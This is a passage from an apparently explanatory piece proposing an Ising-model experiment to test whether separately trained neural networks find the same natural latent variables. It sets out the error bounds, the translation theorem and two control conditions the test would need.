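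One suggested system is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. Two distant blocks of magnets would make better parts than single magnets, because adjacent magnets affect each other directly. If the temperature varies from one grid to the next, both blocks carry information about it. In a cold enough grid, most of the magnets in both blocks also tend to point in the same direction.

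The proposed training objective doesn't include redundancy, so researchers would have to measure separately how well each block reveals Λ. Suppose network A's latent has a redundancy error of 0.03 bits for each block, and network B's latent has a mediation error of 0.02 bits. By the translation theorem, some function of B's latent must then determine A's to within 0.08 bits. If the best translator researchers can train leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, a better translation exists but training has not found it. This conclusion depends on accurate estimates of the errors, and an undetected dependence would make the mediation error look too small.

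The test also needs two controls:

- **A system with no natural latent**, such as three single flips of a coin of unknown bias. If the networks agree just as closely there, their agreement probably comes from their design or training.
- **Networks trained only to predict one block from the other.** Researchers could replace these networks' internal activity with a value calculated from Λ and check whether the predictions stay accurate. Otherwise, the test would show that networks can find natural latents when trained to do so, but not that ordinary training leads to them.

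Nobody appears to have published such a test, for the Ising model or for a large model. Harwood and Gillen's searches for latents covered only very small systems and didn't involve training networks. One practical obstacle is the enormous amount of data and computing needed to estimate the first term for photographs. A small simulated grid would need much less of both, because researchers can calculate its probabilities exactly.
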